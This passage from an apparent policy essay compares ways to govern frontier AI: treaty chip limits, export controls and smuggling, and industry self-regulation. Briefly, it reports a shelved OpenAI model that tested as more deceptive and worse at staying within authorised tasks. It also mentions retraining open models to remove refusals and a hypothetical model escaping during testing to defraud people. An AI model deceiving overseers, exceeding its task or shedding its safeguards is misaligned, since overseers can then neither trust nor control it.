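The draft supports these limits by barring anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. At the speed used above, 16 chips would take almost five years to complete a run of 10²⁴, but 18 days to complete one of 10²². Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if they work on the same job. Governments would also have to find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections, because even a perfect register of new chips would leave the old ones available for secret training.

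An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the system by consensus, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them. Members would ban AI services from those countries, but offer supervised computing power and technical help to any that joined. If a country outside the system moved towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then disrupt the project by cyberattack, and finally seize or disable its hardware. A member that left would have a year to help neutralise its large clusters, and would face the same measures if it then moved towards superintelligence.

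Members of the agreement would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere, and a researcher who moved to a non-member country to continue it would risk arrest. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires states to extend their criminal law to their citizens abroad. Even so, Scher and colleagues write that their non-proliferation measures are aimed mainly at states outside the agreement. They also accept that the political will to adopt the agreement does not yet exist.

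### Why the same danger needs fewer chips each year

Both proposals rely on computing thresholds, which become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take 10²⁴ after a little over four years, so 290 chips could do the work of 29,000. After about seven years, 16 chips would be enough. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer design behind today's language models alone cut the calculations needed about sevenfold.

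Regulators can lower the thresholds to keep up. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel do so whenever a model reaches a known level of ability with less computing power than before. In an emergency, the MIRI draft lets its technical body change them immediately, and the change lasts 30 days unless the Council objects. But every reduction brings more people under supervision, and Scher and colleagues concede that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They therefore also want to ban much research on algorithms, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

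A developer can also spread one training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of data centres with about 5,000 chips each. Six of them could supply the 29,000 chips needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations, if the links between them were good enough. Inspectors who visited only giant sites would miss such a run. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onwards. They also suggest limiting how much data can leave a group of chips, so that the chips could still be used to answer users' questions but not as part of a larger training run.

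Further training of a finished model needs so little computing power that neither proposal does much about it. The retraining of a published model described earlier took 6 × 10²¹ calculations, which 16 H100s could complete in 11 days. That is below the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins and less than a ten-thousandth of Belfield's threshold. Running the model takes even less computing power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their design works only if the halt comes before anyone has trained a catastrophically dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to police the use of models too. Since open-weight models already follow the best closed ones within months, that may leave little time.

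### The Financial Action Task Force as a precedent

In finance, a small club has long made private firms follow its rules almost everywhere. The G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about forty members and is not based on a treaty. Its forty recommendations include making banks check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to apply the recommendations, most through regional sister organisations.

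The club checks these promises by mutual evaluation. A team of officials from other countries studies a government's laws, then spends two weeks or more interviewing its ministries, police and banks. The team rates the laws against each recommendation and separately judges how well they work in practice, including whether money launderers go to prison. A country with poor results usually has a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF may put it on the "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, and it must complete a plan to get off the list. A much shorter blacklist includes North Korea and Iran.

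The FATF cannot fine anyone, and most of the pressure comes from foreign banks, which may demand more paperwork from a listed country's banks, delay their payments or close their accounts. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. Matthew Collin and colleagues found a smaller effect in a 2016 study of bank payment messages: the number of payments that listed countries received fell by up to 10 per cent, and the number they sent did not change. Listed countries often have other troubles that frighten investors, so the effect of the list is difficult to isolate.

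Grey-listing also appears to change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed governments were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime. Pakistan, which was on the list from 2018 to 2022, had long been reluctant to act against Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks. In 2020 its courts convicted him of financing terrorism, and observers widely credited the FATF's pressure.

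The FATF's record also shows the limits of this approach. In 2022 it judged that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws, but far fewer were using them effectively. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze only about 0.2 per cent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. Some banks responded to the rules by dropping charities and money-transfer firms in poor countries. The FATF is also more lenient with powerful countries. Its 2016 evaluation failed the United States on identifying the real owners of companies, but the FATF did not put the country on its grey list.

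Belfield notes that another proposal, for an International AI Organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, already borrows from the FATF. Belfield's agency would mainly check firms and data centres. The FATF has no export ban to enforce its standards, so a chip agreement would have a more direct penalty. But a chip keeps working after its buyer is barred from getting more, whereas a bank needs other banks every day. Requiring regular permits for chips to keep working would narrow this difference. The bigger difference is how much failure each system can tolerate. Laundering does harm roughly in proportion to the money that gets through, so stopping part of it helps. If one model could cause a catastrophe, stopping most dangerous models might only delay it.

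### American chip controls since 2022

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing worldwide. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could buy almost nothing. Each remaining country had a quota of about 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027, which it could double by aligning its export controls with American ones. This came fairly close to Belfield's idea of selling chips in return for regulation, although the condition was more about chip security than AI safety.

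The rule hardly took effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, after protests from industry and partner governments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the formal repeal of most of it came only in November 2026, and also removed the export classification for model weights. In January 2026, Washington had already begun to consider sales of some powerful chips to China case by case, with conditions that included a 25 per cent tariff. The chokepoint is only as firm as US policy, which changed repeatedly.

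Smuggling grew in the same period. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90 per cent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from indictments and press reports of diverted chips and adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The other multiplies the number of Chinese resellers by their likely sales. The results are fairly close, with medians of 530,000 and 700,000, but both methods rely on some of the same cases and press investigations. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which could plausibly be anywhere between 10 and 80 per cent.

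Other evidence also suggests large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls the data patchy. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Belfield's statement in 2024 that most assessments found little diversion was reasonable then but is now out of date.

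Epoch AI's central estimate implies enough chips for about 23 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶, at 29,000 chips each. A run of 10²⁴ needs only about 200 or 300 chips, and one vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered that many at a time. Reselling controlled chips is legal in China, so American prosecutors can pursue the people who ship them but get no help there against the shops that sell them.

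Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In the first, US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro, alleging that they sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent many of them on to China. In the second, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's checks of its sites accounted for only about 86,000. Most of the allegations on the list remain unproven, but in a smaller case a plea deal indicated that 1,776 H100s had reached China.

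Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). This was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

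Huang did not tell the senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, a specialist on China and technology, recounts the company's history in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). In November 2023, three weeks after Washington barred sales to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere in the world, a newly created Singaporean entity became Megaspeed's owner. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days later. Megaspeed had no customers then and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, yet the company continued to receive chips through Nvidia's other customers. McGuire concludes that leaving enforcement to private companies is risky. The case also suggests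 that a developer might easily pass a check of its registered address.

The November 2026 rule responds to some of this by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also covers remote access, since a Chinese developer did not need to smuggle chips if it could rent them abroad. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complains that Chinese developers were using data centres in Southeast Asia in this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to stop such rentals from defeating the limits on shipments.

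Remote access requires a licence above the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A customer just below that threshold would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 38 days for one of 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold makes sense for holding back a rival's frontier laboratories, but it would be far too high for MIRI's purposes.

Leaky controls can still have a large effect. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's big data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. Some of that gap would exist without export controls, because American firms had more money and an earlier start. The controls have also been harder to enforce than a joint agreement would be, because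 the government of China, the main destination, opposes them. If China joined a system like MIRI's, Chinese police would close down the resellers.

### Hierarchy by the strong

Control through chips gives the supplier states power over everyone else. In an article for Völkerrechtsblog, Kumar objects that the United States sorted countries into ranks without their consent, and that those in the middle rank had no right to an explanation and no court to appeal to. Kumar likens this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not, although that treaty's members chose to join it.

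The November rule shows the same inequality on a smaller scale. It exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters from the new licences in the five countries, so such a company can buy chips in Singapore without the licence that its local competitor needs. Singapore's government responded that the country was a "trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies that used it to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). It had few other options, and began talks with American officials about the details.

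Belfield accepts that countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent a certification system, but points out that the existing controls already affect the whole world. Certification would give a country published conditions it could meet, whereas Washington now decides largely by geography and ownership. Kumar concedes that even fair criteria would still divide countries, and that technologically strong countries would have the most influence over how the criteria were written. He prefers shared rules anyway, because they would give the affected states a say. MIRI's draft offers less, since its Council can invite other members to its discussions but gives them no vote.

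Bull would have recognised all this as great-power management and not been surprised that it was unequal. The injustice also weakens the controls, because a country that regards the system as a device for keeping it poor has less reason to search its ports for smuggled chips, and more reason to buy from China once Chinese suppliers have chips to spare.

### Private violators in the plans for verification

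Most research on verifying such agreements assumes that any cheating will be done by a government. Scher and Thiergart say their report could be read as an answer to how the United States and China would verify each other's compliance. They assume the adversary is a well-resourced state and leave weaker ones to future work. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) worries about a non-member state that acquires enough chips to catch up. Because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before leaving, so that the others have time to respond.

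This assumption causes few problems for large companies. Inspections good enough to catch the Chinese or American government should also catch a firm. A firm has no army or intelligence service to help it hide, and its own government will usually let the inspectors in. A small group is weaker than a state, but, like a secret maker of poison gas, it declares nothing that inspectors could check against sales records. The MIRI draft would let it own 16 chips legally. If it secretly linked eighteen such sets through front companies, it would have nearly enough computing power for a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, provided the connections were fast enough. To find it, somebody would have to notice that eighteen apparently unrelated buyers were working together. This is ordinary police work, and it depends on the police in the buyers' countries.

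## The argument for governance by firms, auditors and insurers across borders

Transnational private governance means rules that firms, standards bodies, auditors and insurers make and check across borders. Timber exporters, for example, let private certifiers inspect their forests, and banks send each other payment instructions through a cooperative they own. Unlike chip controls, these rules don't rest on an agreement among governments or on one government strong enough to act alone. They might reach AI developers sooner than a treaty could, because a company can sign a contract or fail an audit even if its government has joined no treaty.

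### Rules that private bodies make

In *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (2009), Abbott and Snidal trace such schemes to the failure of treaties and intergovernmental organisations to regulate international business adequately. Sweatshop scandals and disasters such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India prompted public demands for stricter rules. Most companies fought compulsory rules, but a growing number accepted voluntary standards, which they wrote themselves or with campaigners. Abbott and Snidal place each scheme on a "Governance Triangle" according to the roles of states, firms and non-governmental organisations in it. A company's own code of conduct belongs in the firms' corner, while a labour standard run jointly by companies and unions lies between the corners for firms and non-governmental organisations.

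Abbott and Snidal separate these standards from purely technical ones. A manufacturer that ignores the standard shape for a plug loses customers, so that standard largely enforces itself. A safety standard creates a prisoner's dilemma, because every firm would like its rivals to pay to comply while it saves the money. Somebody has to detect and punish cheating, as with the weapons limit in the earlier example. AI needs both kinds of standard. All developers gain from a common format for reporting test results, but a developer that holds back a profitable model because of a bad result loses money.

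Abbott and Snidal therefore want states to act as "orchestrators" rather than leave the work to private bodies. A state might fund a good scheme, endorse it or require government contractors to follow it. They think states do far too little of this, though it would require less of governments than a treaty does.

Davies (2019), in *Transnational Society as a Mirror of International Society*, finds private counterparts to several of the institutions Bull found among states. Organisations that work across borders have criteria for recognising one another, and the Union of International Associations lists more than 30,000 that meet its criteria. They have common standards, in more than 350 self-regulation schemes, and their own ways of settling disputes. The International Chamber of Commerce's court of arbitration, set up in 1922, has settled far more disputes than the International Court of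 Justice. Transnational organisations also send delegates to each other's conferences. Some resemble great powers, such as the Red Cross, whose principles of neutrality and impartiality many other humanitarian groups have adopted.

Davies also lists seven ways in which these institutions depend on states. For example, governments fund some of them, and national courts intervene when private arbitration fails. Violent groups remain outside because private bodies do not recognise them and the groups do not want recognition. Davies replies that peaceful organisations outnumber terrorist ones by at least eight to one. That is a fair answer to doubts that a private society exists, but it offers little reassurance if one group with a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe.

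### What a rule-breaker stands to lose

An industry body can expel a member or embarrass it in front of its peers. The main industry body for advanced AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among its members and helps them share information. According to the legal publication Lawfare, every major frontier laboratory except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to the forum, which has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. An expelled member would lose some useful information and good publicity, but xAI has operated without these benefits.

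Technical standards describe what a developer should do in enough detail for someone else to check. To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, a company must run a system for managing its AI risks, and a certifier can withdraw the certificate if the company stops. Losing the certificate hurts the company only if a customer or a law requires certification. Governments sometimes make private standards mandatory. Davies notes that more than 100 countries require publicly accountable companies to follow accounting standards that a private body wrote. But ISO/IEC 42001 is mostly about procedure, so a company could comply with it and still release a dangerous model.

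An outside auditor sanctions a company by issuing a bad report or refusing to sign a good one. This works for company accounts because stock exchanges and lenders demand an auditor's signature, whereas an AI developer can usually release a model without one. The company also tends to choose and pay its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes that AI companies should not fund the work of defining what counts as safe, although they could pay for shared testing equipment. It adds that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

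Insurers can raise a careless firm's premium or refuse to cover it. But they price the claims they might have to pay, which can be much smaller than the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. But if the developer and its insurer could together pay only $20 billion, the expected payout is $20 million a year, a fiftieth as much. A premium based on that payout gives the developer far too little reason to be careful. A rich developer can also go without insurance unless a law or a lender requires it.

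Customers can write safety conditions into their contracts, then sue a supplier that breaks them or take their business elsewhere. Contracts are easy to enforce across borders, partly because more than 170 states have agreed by treaty to enforce foreign arbitration awards. How much pressure customers can apply depends on what the developer sells. If certification costs a firm $500 million a year in testing and delays, and the customers who insist on it bring in $2 billion of profit, the firm will get certified. A firm that gives its models away and makes its money from advertising may have no such customers.

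Cloud companies have the quickest sanction, because they can suspend a developer's access to rented computers within minutes. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon's cloud division suspended the social network Parler for failing to remove violent posts. Parler went offline but returned about a month later with another host. Some cloud companies also have a financial reason to be lenient, because they have invested in AI developers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Suspension also doesn't affect a developer with its own data centre or someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

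### Ball's licensed private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes a system for the United States that combines standards, audits and legal liability. A legislature would set up a commission to license several competing private regulators. A developer could choose one, which would publish safety and security standards and audit the developer every year. In return, the developer would get a "safe harbour" from tort law, under which people claim compensation for wrongful harm. Someone harmed by a customer's misuse of the model could not sue the developer unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would remain liable for its own use of a model, for instance if one escaped during testing and began defrauding people.

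Ball prefers this to ordinary lawsuits because AI is a general-purpose technology like the telephone. Victims of a phone scam cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks it would be similarly unreasonable to hold an AI developer responsible for everything people do with its technology. Ball is also wary of a government regulator, because it might be short of money and slow to adopt new technology, and every profession that AI threatens would lobby it.

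Competition among regulators could reward the most lenient. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would end the safe harbour for every developer it had certified. A careful firm would then have a reason to avoid a lax regulator, because it could lose its own protection after another firm's disaster. But if most leading developers used the same regulator, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once, and a government might hesitate to do that.

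Ball writes that private governance organisations "operate more readily across international lines than do governments", and that private governance is therefore the approach most likely to help countries cooperate in the long term. The paper gives no example. The claim is plausible for testing and auditing, since the big accounting firms have offices almost everywhere. The incentive to join is much less likely to work across borders, because a developer in Shenzhen whom American victims cannot realistically sue would gain little from protection under American tort law. Other countries would have to pass similar laws, and some have much less private litigation to protect developers from. Ball also concedes that publishers of open-weight models cannot guarantee their safeguards.

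### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has tried self-regulation for longer than the AI industry has existed in its present form. Between 1980 and 1990, a period that included the Bhopal disaster, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent to 14 per cent. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required firms to reduce waste but did not specify by how much. Each firm assessed its own progress. When King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

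King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, then compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, although total emissions from the industry fell by nearly half. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for lasting differences between firms, a method that can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement down.

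The programme required third-party certification from 2005, but this outside inspection did not obviously help. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either.

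The programme itself may have prevented accidents, however. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that joining it reduced accidents by about three a year per 100 plants, or 69 per cent. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 a year per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. One possible reason for the contrast with emissions is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, AI firms might cooperate well on protecting their weights from theft, which they want to do anyway, and less well on preventing misuse that harms others.

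Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began. This protection gives firms a good reason to join, but it could also reduce the pressure on them to become safer.

### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They feared that another accident could put them all out of business (E&E News, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). INPO sends experienced plant operators to inspect and score each plant. In its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular problems (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear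 the example for safety culture*). Most observers consider INPO a success. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) uses nuclear power and aviation to argue that voluntary bodies could be valuable for AI too.

US nuclear companies have an unusual financial reason to care about each other's safety. *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a 2025 fact sheet from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how they share the cost of an accident under the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurance covers the first $500 million of claims from the public. Beyond that, every plant owner in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. With 95 reactors in the pool, this comes to about $15 billion. A company with 20 reactors could owe over $3 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

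Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and credits it with producing INPO. Fear of forced closure was probably the stronger motive, since the charge in 1979 was only $5 million per reactor. The insurance requirement better explains why companies stay in INPO. The regulator makes each site carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for its own clean-up costs, and only one company, which the industry owns, sells it. INPO's scores affect what a plant pays, and Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

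The regulator also gives force to INPO's criticism. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice given the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. William Reilly, who co-chaired the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, praised INPO as a complement to government regulation and "not a substitute" for it. His commission considered a similar body for oil drilling but saw obstacles. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that only 26 companies owned American reactors, at 66 sites, and that all of them relied completely on government permission to operate.

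Frontier AI has even fewer companies, which should make peer inspection easier. But they compete fiercely, whereas regulation had limited competition among nuclear utilities, as King and Lenox note. AI firms also have no duty to pay for each other's accidents. Congress could create one by copying Price-Anderson, and a developer that might owe billions for a rival's mistake would want to see the rival's test results.

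The nuclear model is weaker across borders. Operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and Tokyo Electric was a member when its reactors at Fukushima melted down in 2011. No single regulator backs the association's reviews, and its members do not share a liability pool like the American one. For an accident in the United States, the main international agreement to which the country belongs would add at most about $57 million, compared with the $15 billion that American owners would have to pay.

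### The code for private security companies

Private security companies often work in war zones where the local government cannot police them. In September 2007 guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Three years later, after talks that the Swiss government helped to organise, 58 companies signed an International Code of Conduct, which restricts their use of force and requires them to vet and train their guards. More than 700 companies had signed by 2013, when companies, governments and civil society groups founded an association in Geneva to certify members, monitor them and hear complaints. Most signatories never joined it. Signing the code had cost them almost nothing, whereas members had to pay fees and undergo inspections.

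The association can suspend or expel a company, which matters to companies whose customers care about membership. The US State Department required membership of companies bidding for its main contract to protect diplomats, and Swiss law requires firms that provide security services abroad from Switzerland to sign the code. Russia's Wagner Group fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries without joining, and its customers, including the Russian state, did not ask for certification.

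### Restraint and outside audits at AI firms in 2026

Some AI firms have held back models they could have sold. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, giving access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On that trend, the restriction gave defenders roughly seven months before other developers caught up. Anthropic itself released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

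OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, cited in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. A leading firm therefore accepted a delay of some weeks in a close race, but it might not accept one of several years, or one that let a rival win. OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so a less careful company could have released the model despite the same results.

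Outside auditors can check such decisions only if the company lets them see enough. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publication could speed up other developers. The concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers dependent on METR's judgement.

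METR did use its access to criticise Anthropic, saying that the company's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration. But a company that dislikes such a finding can refuse to cooperate next time. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* makes the same objection to the US government's voluntary testing of new models, which laboratories can abandon whenever they like. Six companies have since promised the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, as Reuters reported in December, but that promise is also voluntary.

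### The antitrust obstacle

A company can lawfully delay its own model, but agreeing with competitors that they will all delay theirs may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they sell. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

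Similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, and the subscribers may well lose. But even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers cautious. Antitrust law has hampered self-regulation before, and King and Lenox give it as one reason the chemical association had so little power to punish its members. Ball thinks even sharing safety information directly could be risky for AI firms, and suggests passing it through a neutral body.

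A neutral body could help firms compare test methods or warn each other about attacks. It might not protect a joint pause from antitrust law, because a pause keeps products off the market whoever arranges it. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, since companies could use safety as an excuse to keep out new competitors. An American exemption would also leave companies exposed to competition law in Europe and elsewhere. Governments could avoid most of these difficulties by ordering the pause themselves, but it would then no longer be private governance.

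### Firms that decline to join

A private rule has force when a firm that stays out would lose something it cannot easily replace. Acceptance by the firm's competitors is not enough. An American nuclear company that stayed out would lose its insurance and then its licence, and a security company would lose the State Department as a customer. By contrast, a chemical company could leave Responsible Care and go on selling chemicals.

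Most AI developers are currently closer to the chemical company. A start-up that rents its computers and sells to banks could come under pressure if cloud companies, insurers and banks all demanded the same safety certificate, even without action by its own government. A large company with its own data centres and cash could refuse, as could a developer abroad whose local cloud companies and customers did not care about the certificate. Someone using a downloaded model in secret has no insurer, customers or cloud account to lose.

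Wide membership would also prove little if the members had written lenient rules. In *The Silicon Valley Effect*, Arun (2025) argues that the leading AI companies already influence laws and treaties around the world to protect their business. Arun proposes harmonising laws across countries in the public interest, because a company facing strict rules in one place can develop harmful products in another.

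One way to deal with refusal is to make membership compulsory. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that polices American stockbrokers. Firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and a government agency approves its rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a 2026 proposal for a frontier AI regulator on the same model, according to Lawfare. If Congress made membership compulsory, American developers could not opt out, but developers based and selling elsewhere still could.

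## The argument that controls will leak and societies should prepare

Treaties, chip controls and audits act mainly on developers, before a dangerous model gets out. Once thousands of people have copies, a government has to deal with each of them, and so would a world government. Some writers conclude that societies should expect dangerous models to spread and put most of their effort into what they call resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), an early academic version of the case, presents adaptation as a complement to controls that reduces the harm a capability does once it has spread.

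### Why nobody can recall a published model

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models have "no undo button". The developer does not know who holds copies, and those copies still work if the developer deletes the original file. Licence terms give little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

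Users can also retrain a published model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, because the refusals depend on weights that users can change. Any filters that protected a hosted version run on the developer's computers and aren't included with the published model. Özcan and colleagues add that users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident while retraining a model for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change.

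Because developers can never withdraw a model they have published, societies can do little about models already in circulation except defend against them. A developer whose model is still on its own servers has a reason to wait, since it can publish later. Özcan and colleagues argue for waiting and want each release to depend on evidence of safety.

### Koonin on the limits of verification

In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) argues that governments can regulate how people use AI within their own borders, but not how the whole world develops it. One of his three reasons is that compliance would be hard to verify. Nuclear programmes need large plants that satellites can see. Biological weapons programmes need much less infrastructure, but may still leave traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA or a campaign to vaccinate the attacker's own population. AI development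 leaves the fewest traces, because training a model on rented computers looks much like running a weather forecast.

Koonin's next reason is that states act out of self-interest. They keep agreements that require little sacrifice and abandon those that require a lot, as they have with promises to cut greenhouse gases, and limits on AI would reduce their military power as well as their wealth. The last reason is that AI is useful to many people. Few voters mind going without a nuclear weapons programme, but restraint on AI would slow drug development and worsen medical diagnosis, so doctors and farmers would oppose it along with the AI industry. A global sovereign would end the rivalry between states, but it would still have to find hidden projects, and its citizens would still want the medicines that AI could help develop.

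The verification argument is strong for copied models and small training runs but weaker for frontier models. Koonin writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" for a determined developer, but the largest training runs need enormous data centres. Inspectors could find these, even if they had to go inside to learn what the chips were doing.

Koonin still wants some rules. American laboratories would have to keep records of their models' capabilities and accidents for a government body to inspect, and states would negotiate narrow agreements, for example against AI systems built to design biological weapons. Most of the remaining effort would go into protecting infrastructure and keeping the United States at the frontier. But other governments can also decide to pursue the frontier, and the resulting race would make every agreement harder to keep.

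### Resilience as the neglected defence

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want many kinds of defence besides aligning the models themselves, and consider resilience the most neglected. They accept that AI will transform society, but think it will do so only as fast as people and organisations change.

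That is reassuring about AI's effects in general but less so about attacks. A hospital has to test a software update and schedule its installation around patient care, whereas a criminal gang can use a new tool the day it gets it. If organisations are the bottleneck, they may slow defence more than offence. This is a good reason to spend money on resilience, though the same delays may mean it comes too late.

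### The case for open models

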